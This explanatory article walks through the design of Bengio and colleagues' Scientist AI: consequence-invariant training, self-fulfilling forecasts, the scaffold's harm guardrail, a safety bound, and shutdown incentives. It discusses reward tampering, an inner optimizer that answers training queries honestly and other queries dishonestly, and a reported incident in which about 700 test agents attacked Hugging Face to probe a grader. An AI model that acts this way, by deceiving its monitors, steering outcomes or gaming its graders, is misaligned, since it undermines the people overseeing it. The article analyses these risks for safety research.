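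The training target also leaves the system almost no choice of answer, because the data and the prior determine a single correct probability for nearly every query. The exceptions are queries that assume something to which the model assigns zero probability. The posterior is then zero divided by zero, so any answer satisfies the training objective, and a hidden goal could determine which one the system gives. The paper proposes detecting and rejecting such queries.

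It also argues that more computing power makes this kind of system safer, because a larger network with more training comes closer to the correct probabilities. If a system can tamper with its reward, more computing power may instead help it find out how. This safety argument, like the rest of the defence, depends on the designers using the right reward, leaving it at its original strength and preventing the system's outputs from affecting it.

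### Raising the reward to a power

Designers often want more of the best objects than proportional sampling gives them. They can get this by raising the reward to a power β before training. For the bank, this has the following effect:

| β | Loan losses | False rumour | Faulty payment system | Forecast of another run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 percent | 30.0 percent | 10.0 percent | 35 percent |
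| 2 | 78.3 percent | 19.6 percent | 2.2 percent | 42 percent |
| 4 | 94.0 percent | 5.9 percent | 0.07 percent | 48 percent |
| 8 | 99.6 percent | 0.4 percent | less than 0.001 percent | 50 percent |

As β grows, the sampler approaches a maximizer. Lowering λ to 1/β in the entropy-regularized version has the same effect. Tiapkin and colleagues raised the reward to powers of 4, 8, 10 and 16 in their molecule experiments, so a "proportional" sampler in the literature may be close to a maximizer of the original reward.

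*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that adjusting this setting, the temperature, can turn a GFlowNet into an approximate optimizer when discussing how the system could search for helpful explanations to answer a query. But a Bayesian predictor samples from the posterior only when β = 1. A higher power makes it overconfident, as when the forecast above rises from 35 to 50 percent. It will also hardly ever consider a rare explanation, even if that explanation is the only one that predicts a disaster.

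When the data are fixed, the only harm is overconfidence. Even a pure maximizer of prior times likelihood can't change last year's records, so it has no more reason than the proportional sampler to influence depositors.

### Errors in a learned reward

The designers of the molecule task couldn't measure how well each of 10^16 possible structures binds to the target protein, so they used a trained model's prediction as the reward. A sampler then produces molecules in proportion to their predicted quality, including those the model overrates. Tiapkin and colleagues compared the samples with the model's predictions, so their tests can't reveal this kind of error.

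Suppose the bank's sampler can also propose a fourth explanation, which should have a weight close to zero, but a learned scoring model gives it 10. The sampler will propose it half the time, since 10 is half of the new total of 20, while a maximizer will propose it every time. Proportional sampling helps because it still proposes the sound explanations the other half of the time.

Sampling in proportion to reward can do worse than maximizing when the errors are small but numerous. For example, there might be a million worthless explanations, and the scoring model might mistakenly give a weight of 1 to one in every thousand. Those thousand errors have a total weight of 1,000, compared with 10 for the three sound explanations, so 99 percent of the samples are worthless. A maximizer would still propose loan losses, because no single error scores above 6.

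The Scientist AI can't avoid learned rewards entirely. A theory usually covers only some aspects of the world, so computing its exact likelihood would require another intractable sum. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests estimating the likelihood with the system's own inference network. The paper predicts that poor estimates will mostly be too low, which would count against theories that are hard to compute with. It also warns that in a world model trained in the usual way, an optimizing system can find "false treasures", high rewards that exist only in the model. It proposes keeping many theories under consideration, training on more simulated examples, and putting confidence intervals around the predictions.

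The paper's plan for choosing scientific experiments has the same weakness. Developers would repeatedly sample a candidate experiment, a theory and a simulated result, and use these samples to train a network that estimates how informative each experiment would be. A GFlowNet would then propose experiments with higher estimates more often. The training never uses real results, so it can't reward the generator for tampering with them. But the generator could still favour experiments that the estimator overrates, and some of those might be dangerous. The paper therefore adds a separate safety check before anyone carries out an experiment.

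These errors waste samples and mislead readers, but they don't give the sampler an incentive to influence the world. That would change if the scoring model were trained on people's reactions. A model trained to predict which explanations readers find convincing would give high weights to persuasive ones, whether or not they were true.

### Rewards that the answer can change

Now suppose the reward does depend on events after publication. A predictor publishes one of two economic outlooks for a region, and each helps bring about what it predicts. The optimistic outlook comes true with probability 0.9 if people read it, and the pessimistic one with probability 0.3. The reward is the probability that the published outlook comes true.

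A maximizer always publishes the optimistic outlook, while a proportional sampler publishes it 75 percent of the time and the pessimistic one 25 percent of the time. The sampler still favours the more reliably self-fulfilling outlook, but less strongly than the maximizer does.

That protection disappears when one answer affects many outcomes. Suppose the same outlook covers ten regions, the results are independent, and the reward is the probability that all ten predictions come true. The weights are 0.9^10, or about 0.35, for the optimistic outlook and 0.3^10, or about 0.000006, for the pessimistic one, so the sampler chooses the optimistic outlook 3^10, or 59,049, times as often. Scoring ten outcomes jointly has the same effect as raising the reward for a single outcome to the tenth power. If the predictor instead chose a separate outlook for each region, the odds for each choice would stay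 at 3 to 1, because the joint weight would be the product of one weight per region.

A predictor using Bayesian inference learns from evidence by multiplying probabilities across many outcomes. If hidden loan losses make each of ten records twice as likely as a false rumour does, the combined likelihood ratio is 1,024 to 1 in favour of loan losses. This is harmless because both explanations are tested against the same ten records. In the outlook example, each answer is tested against outcomes that it has helped to produce, so the same multiplication rewards influence.

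A sampler trained only on fixed data has no such reward, but there may still be several forecasts, called fixed points, that would each prove accurate once published. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice among them to explicit, inspectable code outside the predictor.

An operator can also bring the problem back by asking a question. Suppose someone asks a well-trained sampler what a bank did this year, given that it avoided a run. The sampler will propose each plan in proportion to its plausibility multiplied by its chance of working. If two plans are equally plausible, it will propose one that works 90 percent of the time three times as often as one that works 30 percent of the time. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes that sampling likely plans in this way might mimic reward maximization. The goal comes from the operator's question and not from the training loss,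 but anyone who carries out the plans will be acting on it. The paper's safeguard is a second copy of the system, which estimates the harm and blocks dangerous answers.

### The Explainer

The 2026 version of the Scientist AI has two learned parts. The Predictor assigns probabilities to statements. The Explainer proposes a few statements that may help to answer a query, and the Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true.

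Suppose the query is whether a bank will fail this year, and the Explainer proposes the statement that the bank has understated its loan losses. The Predictor gives this statement a 30 percent chance of being true. It puts the chance of failure at 50 percent if the statement is true and 5 percent if it is false. The forecast is the weighted average, 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 18.5 percent. When there are many statements, the system estimates this average by sampling combinations of true and false.

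The Explainer also helps to train the Predictor. Most of the data record people's claims, such as a bank chairman's statement that the bank's deposits were safe. For each claim, the Explainer must include what was claimed, in this case that the deposits were safe, among the possible explanations. The Predictor then has to learn how likely the claim is to be true, as well as how likely a chairman is to make it.

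If the Predictor's probabilities are consistent with one another, the Explainer can't change the forecast by choosing a different statement, because averaging correctly over any statement gives the same answer. A real network won't be perfectly consistent. Suppose the Explainer had instead proposed that a larger bank will buy this one. If the Predictor gives that a 40 percent chance, and puts the chance of failure at 2 percent with a sale and 20 percent without one, the forecast is 12.8 percent. This choice of statement moves the forecast by almost 6 points.

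The Explainer's training therefore needs the same protection as the Predictor's. Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal for the Predictor that depends on what its deployed answers bring about. Their definition of a prediction includes forecasts averaged over the Explainer's statements, which suggests that the rule covers both parts. But they state the training conditions for the Predictor and don't give the Explainer an objective of its own, so whether it meets them depends on the reward that developers choose:

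| Possible reward for the Explainer | Main risk |
|---|---|
| Prior times likelihood on fixed data | Errors in the estimated likelihood |
| How much a statement reduces the Predictor's uncertainty | Statements about which the Predictor is wrongly confident |
| How often users accept the explanation | An incentive to persuade |
| Accuracy on events after publication | An incentive to influence those events |

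The reward in the first row is closest to the one Hu and colleagues used for lines of reasoning, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests something like the reward in the second row for finding short explanations. Neither reward depends on what happens after publication, so both can meet the condition, while the rewards in the last two rows break it.

Even when the reward is based on fixed data, there is still a feedback loop inside the computer. The Explainer's proposals influence what the Predictor learns, and the Predictor's probabilities may then determine the reward for later proposals. One of Hu and colleagues' methods has a similar loop, alternating between sampling lines of reasoning and training the language model on them. Two networks trained this way could reinforce each other's mistakes, much as a forecast can make itself come true. But the loop changes only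 the networks' parameters, and the fixed data limit how large a shared mistake can become. Bengio and colleagues also require the correct posterior to be the only minimum of the Predictor's objective, so further training should reduce such mistakes.

The loop would reach the outside world if the Explainer could run web searches or call other software. Bengio and colleagues allow tools that make the current answer more accurate, and say that any learned component that chooses tool calls should be judged by whether it lowers the training loss, not by its effect on the world. The two standards give the same result for a search of an archive. If a tool can send a message to a bank's depositors, the loss must not include what the depositors do next.

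## Training that takes no account of deployment

A predictor trained on its own published forecasts can raise its score by changing events, while one trained on an archive can't. Bengio and colleagues base the design of the Scientist AI's Predictor, which assigns probabilities to statements, on this difference. They call their method consequence-invariant training because nothing in training may depend on the effects of the Predictor's answers once people use them. The project belongs to LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio launched in 2025.

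LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the problem with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game.

### Facts and claims

The Predictor takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), the probability that y is true if x is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior,

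P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where D_n is a fixed dataset of n records and P_0 is a prior that favours explanations with short descriptions. The training objective J must be zero if Q matches the posterior on every query and positive otherwise. Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor honest, although the posterior itself can be wrong if the data are poor.

Before training, a program marks every record as a fact or a claim, a step called contextualization. Facts include direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven statements. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. The bank chairman's assurance that deposits were safe is one example.

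Suppose 90 percent of banks are safe, and a bank's chairman says it is safe 99 percent of the time when it is and 95 percent of the time when it isn't. The chairman's statement then raises the probability that the bank is safe from 90 to only 90.4 percent. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which people flood the internet with pages claiming that the Earth is flat. A model that imitates text would learn to repeat the claim, whereas the Scientist AI would mostly learn about the people making the claim.

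Contextualization is also meant to stop the Predictor from picking up goals by imitation. People write to persuade and to get what they want, and a model trained to continue their text may learn to do the same. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the sorting program but no finished algorithm.

### What training may not reward

The central rule covers the objective, the method of updating the parameters and the choice of which saved version to keep. None of them may reward, penalize, rank or select a Predictor for the realized, predicted or desired consequences of deploying its answers. For the newspaper's AI, this would forbid:

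- scoring a published forecast by whether a run followed, or keeping the version with the lowest error after publication (realized consequences);
- scoring forecasts against a simulation of how depositors would react to them (predicted consequences);
- giving a bonus for forecasts that keep depositors calm (desired consequences).

The ban on predicted consequences also covers actor-critic training, where a critic's ratings can reward influence. The ban on desired consequences rules out training the Predictor even to prevent harm. A Predictor rewarded for preventing bank runs would have an incentive to understate their probability. Bengio and colleagues therefore leave harm prevention to a separate program that decides which answers to release.

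### Asking what an answer would do

The Predictor must be able to forecast the effects of its own answers, so it is not consequence-blind. Bengio and colleagues treat a published answer as an intervention, written do(Q̃ = q), meaning that something outside the model sets the published forecast to q. An analyst who sees a well-informed newspaper publish a forecast of 90 percent may conclude that the bank is weak. If she knows that someone set the number by hand, she learns what depositors are about to read but nothing about the bank's condition. An intervention can therefore change the Predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past.

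According to Fornasiere and colleagues, training asks only hypothetical questions about the effect of an answer, such as how likely an event would be "if you were to output q". For the bank-run formula used earlier, the correct answers are:

| Forecast published (percent) | 0 | 10 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a run (percent) | 8.1 | 10 | 47.6 | 60 | 71.8 | 90 | 94.6 |

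Each question has one correct answer, and answering it does not involve publishing anything. Training may simulate what follows a published forecast, but it must not let any signal flow back through that forecast into the Predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small situations in which a forecast affects the outcome and adding the results to the dataset.

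They also describe one way to build the objective, by splitting it into two parts:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D_n) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

The first part trains the Predictor to explain the records. The second trains its answers about the future to agree with those explanations. The stop-gradient, sg, treats the explanations as constants. Suppose the Predictor's explanation of the records implies that 30 percent of depositors react to a published warning, but its forecast for next month implies 50 percent. Without the stop-gradient, training could remove the mismatch by changing either number. With it, training can only move the forecast toward 30 percent, so the explanation of the past isn't changed to fit the forecast. The method assumes that the causal laws behind past events also govern future ones.

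### Relabelling equally likely futures

Bengio and colleagues also formally define having no stake in the outcome. Suppose a fair coin toss tomorrow will decide which of two otherwise identical banks a regulator inspects. Swapping the banks' names in every possible future leaves all the prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor that has no stake in which bank is inspected should give matching answers before and after the swap.

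In general, let σ be a reversible relabelling of possible worlds that leaves the past alone and preserves every prior probability. Let σQ be the predictor that answers each query as Q would answer the relabelled query. Consequence-invariance then means, for every such σ:

- for a predictor, Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) on every query;
- for an objective, J(Q) = J(σQ);
- for a training process, a step from Q to Q′ is exactly as likely as a step from σQ to σQ′.

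They prove that the posterior satisfies the first condition, since relabelling changes neither the prior nor the dataset. A useless predictor that always outputs 50 percent also satisfies it. They require the objective and the training process to be invariant, but not every Predictor produced during training, because a half-trained one will make lopsided errors.

An objective that favours a particular outcome breaks the second condition. If it ranks one of two equally accurate predictors higher because that predictor's answers get the first bank inspected, then relabelling the banks by swapping their names reverses the ranking.

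### A random walk

The paper's main example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a line of whole numbers. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast when that forecast is between 25 and 75 percent. Any forecast in that range is therefore accurate, and whoever chooses the forecasts can steer the marker.

Swapping left and right gives a mirror image of this world that is just as likely under the prior. An invariant predictor's forecast of a right step at position z must therefore equal its forecast of a left step at −z. Here is how four strategies fare:

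| Strategy | Forecast of a right step at −4 | At −1 | At 0 | At 1 | At 4 | Passes the mirror test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer toward 3 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 25 | No |
| Steer toward 0 | 75 | 75 | 50 | 25 | 25 | Yes |
| Steer away from 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 75 | Yes |
| Don't steer | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | Yes |

Steering toward 3 fails the mirror test because a predictor that pushes right at position 1 would have to push left at −1, away from 3. Bengio and colleagues point out that steering toward 0 passes, because 0 is its own mirror image. It is also effective, keeping the marker within one step of 0 about 78 percent of the time. The mirror test would therefore offer no protection if 0 were a disaster.

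Steering the marker away from 0 in either direction also passes the mirror test, and this case matters more for a predictor whose only possible goal is a good score. Under the quadratic rule, an accurate forecast of 50 percent scores 0.50 on average, while an accurate forecast of 25 or 75 percent scores 0.625. Such a predictor can therefore raise its average score by steering toward either side. The mirror test detects a preference for one side over the other, so it misses the preference for predictable outcomes that an accuracy score creates. In this example, only the explicit ban on rewarding consequences rules out training for that preference.

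Other symmetries rule out more kinds of steering. In a second example, the positions form a ring and the marker starts at a random point. An invariant predictor can't distinguish the starting points, so it can't steer toward any particular position. But it could still forecast 75 percent everywhere, which treats all positions alike and makes each step more predictable. Bengio and colleagues say the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist and whether the Predictor's queries can express them. They do not analyse either question, and real banks and elections seldom have exact mirror images.

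### Choosing which forecast to publish

A program called the scaffold decides what to do with the Predictor's answers. It looks for a fixed point, a forecast q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q)).

In the bank example, 10, 60 and 90 percent all qualify. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing among them without regard to consequences, for instance by taking the least committal forecast, which would presumably be 60 percent. Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, which would be 10 percent, provided the criterion is explicit and someone audits it.

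The scaffold also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. It compares the log-odds of a specified harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), with the answer released and with the answer withheld, and blocks the answer if releasing it raises the log-odds by at least a threshold amount. Suppose the harm is a bank run, which has a 20 percent chance of happening if the newspaper prints nothing. Publishing a forecast of 60 percent raises the log-odds by 1.79 and publishing 90 percent raises them by 3.58, while publishing 10 percent lowers them. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail releases only the 10 percent forecast.

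The hospital example is harder because it has no fixed point. Bengio and colleagues say that the scaffold can then choose the forecast with the smallest gap between prediction and result. In the hospital example, that forecast is 70 percent, the same harmful forecast that a score-maximizing predictor would choose, although here the scaffold's rule is at fault. The guardrail would not block it, because the patients would also get no extra care if there were no forecast.

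The scaffold may also contain an agent with goals of its own. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) propose that an agent plan and suggest actions while the Predictor estimates their likely harms and benefits. They describe how about 700 agents in an OpenAI security test attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents mainly wanted to learn how an automated grader worked, because they wrongly believed it would inspect their activity records. If a scaffold contained such an agent, the Predictor would have no stake in the agent's plans, but the agent could try many plans until it found one that the Predictor mistakenly rated as safe. Lu and Bengio therefore add independent checks, restricted access and human approval.

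### The safety bound

Training might produce a dangerous Predictor before it reaches the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, even with the guardrail in place, raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit compared with never answering. They sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar losses and define two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the parameters are random.
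- C_bad is the most that training can multiply that share within a band.

At every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous Predictor is then at most C_bad × R_shell. This is because the overall probability is a weighted average of each band's share of dangerous Predictors, and no band's share can exceed that product. For example, if no band starts with more than one dangerous Predictor in a billion and training multiplies a band's share by at most 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

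The bound is useful only if both quantities are small, and the paper argues informally that they are. It argues that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. For example, a guardrail might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users of a mental-health chatbot. If 1 percent of Predictors would make any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, only one Predictor in 10^20000 would make all 10,000. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, likewise argues that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

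Bengio and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the tiny number in the example depends on it. Mistakes often have a common cause. If 1 percent of Predictors underestimated all slow psychological harm, that one bias could produce all 10,000 mistakes, and 1 percent of Predictors would be dangerous. In the paper's appendix, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that the argument can fail if harmful errors barely affect the loss.

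The case for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training has no signal that points toward dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. Nobody can compute either quantity in practice. The main results and the conditions they depend on are:

| Result | Condition |
|---|---|
| The probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Training multiplies the dangerous share by a limited factor |
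| Confident answers that the posterior doesn't support become rare | Training converges to the posterior on the questions people ask |
| With enough computing power, the guarded system becomes safe | Training converges, and the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail throughout deployment |

The title of LawZero's 2026 press release for the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, overstates these results, which limit the probability of a dangerous Predictor but don't rule one out.

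### No reward for staying on

Consequence-invariant training removes both of the shutdown incentives that the flood agency's predictor had, because no answer can change the number of records that the loss covers. The Predictor's training loss is the same whether it runs for another month or is switched off. More generally, Lu and Bengio write that the Predictor can forecast a change in the world, but "causing that change does not increase its training objective".

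An answer can still affect whether the system stays on. If the operator will keep the system running only when it forecasts less than a 50 percent chance of shutdown, forecasts of 0 and 100 percent are again both accurate, and the Predictor's training doesn't favor either. If the scaffold must choose the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, and the Predictor predicts fewer flood deaths with the system running, the scaffold will publish 0 percent. The system would then be acting to keep itself running because of a rule in its code. Auditors could at least find that rule. Designers could also count it as a harm if people lose the ability to inspect, retrain or shut down the system, which is one of the paper's own examples of harm.

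### Later versions and their data

The rule allows developers to train a new version on a larger dataset that includes the results of earlier forecasts. If they just refit the bank forecaster to the latest results, a first forecast of 70 percent drifts up to 90. Contextualized records can prevent this drift, but it can return if the records leave out the forecasts. If the records show that the newspaper published 70 percent and that runs followed 71.8 percent of the time, the next Predictor can learn how depositors respond to that forecast without assuming that the risk has risen for other reasons.

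An earlier Predictor could still shape the data used to train its successor. Bengio and colleagues reply that it gets no reward for doing so, because its training uses only the data that existed at the time. This addresses the worry about training but not how developers choose between versions. A company might drop a Predictor because its published forecasts often failed, and keep one whose forecasts helped bring about what they predicted. The ban on choosing saved versions by their results after deployment covers the clearest case. It is less clear how the ban applies to decisions about which designs to fund or withdraw, where no responsible operator would ignore a harmful accident.

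The paper proposes starting each version of the Predictor from random parameters. Doing so would weaken this kind of selection, because a chance tendency to influence events would not pass directly to the next version, though the data and design would still carry over. The safety bound also covers only one Predictor, and the paper leaves interactions among several to future work.

### Inner optimizers and outside criticism

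Even if training never rewards influence, a trained network might contain an inner optimizer, a part that searches for outputs that serve some goal. Rubi and Johannes showed that developers can't use an archive to distinguish an honest predictor from one that would exploit its influence later. The Scientist AI's objective also covers questions about the future and possible harms, so a Predictor whose answers to them differed from the posterior would have a higher loss. In practice, though, developers can train on only some of the possible queries, and for future events they have no outcomes to check the answers against. An inner optimizer that could recognize training queries might answer those honestly and others dishonestly.

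Bengio and colleagues reply that a dangerous inner optimizer would have to show up in the system's written explanations or keep up a coordinated pattern of errors, which they expect to be rare. They accept that a network might have beliefs it can't express in words, so this reply again depends mainly on the bound.

A commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which describes the 2025 version of the design, argues that a powerful system would probably form hypotheses about itself. Any error in its model of the world could then have the same effect as a persistent goal, even if the system had no hidden aims. This is a serious objection to the claim that harmful errors are rarely coordinated, since one false belief about the system's own role could bias thousands of answers in the same direction.

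*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system can't learn the right causal model without acting or making causal assumptions. Suppose the archive shows that bank runs often follow public warnings. The warnings may cause the runs, or weak banks may attract both. Say that publishing a forecast of 90 percent would lead to a 90 percent chance of a run under the first explanation and a 20 percent chance under the second. A Predictor that finds the two equally likely will answer 55 percent, which is honest but may be far from the truth. A reply in the same discussion points out that a system can assume that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The archive can also include other people's experiments. But depositors' reactions to a new and widely trusted AI may not be in any archive.

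The same critic worries that a system asked how to cure cancer might recommend building an AI agent to do it. Consequence-invariance doesn't prevent this, since the recommendation could be an honest answer. The guardrail would have to detect the danger and block the recommendation.

### Testing the design

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that consequence-invariance is hard to test from a system's answers alone. To show a violation, a tester must find a relabelling that preserves the prior but changes the relevant events. Auditors can more easily check the training code and records for forbidden signals, but the paper leaves open exactly how the absence of such signals relates to the formal definition.

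The paper proposes a way to test the safety bound. Developers would train many Predictors from different random parameters, group them by loss, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but a search that found none would not confirm it. The search could miss a share of one in a million, which could still be too high for a widely used system.

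Bengio told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, in April 2026 that training an honest system requires changing only the training objective and the data processing. Both changes are large, and a Predictor that starts from random parameters would need its own full training run. The July paper reports no experiments, and Lu and Bengio's September article adds none on the Predictor. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* described researchers as still building the system.
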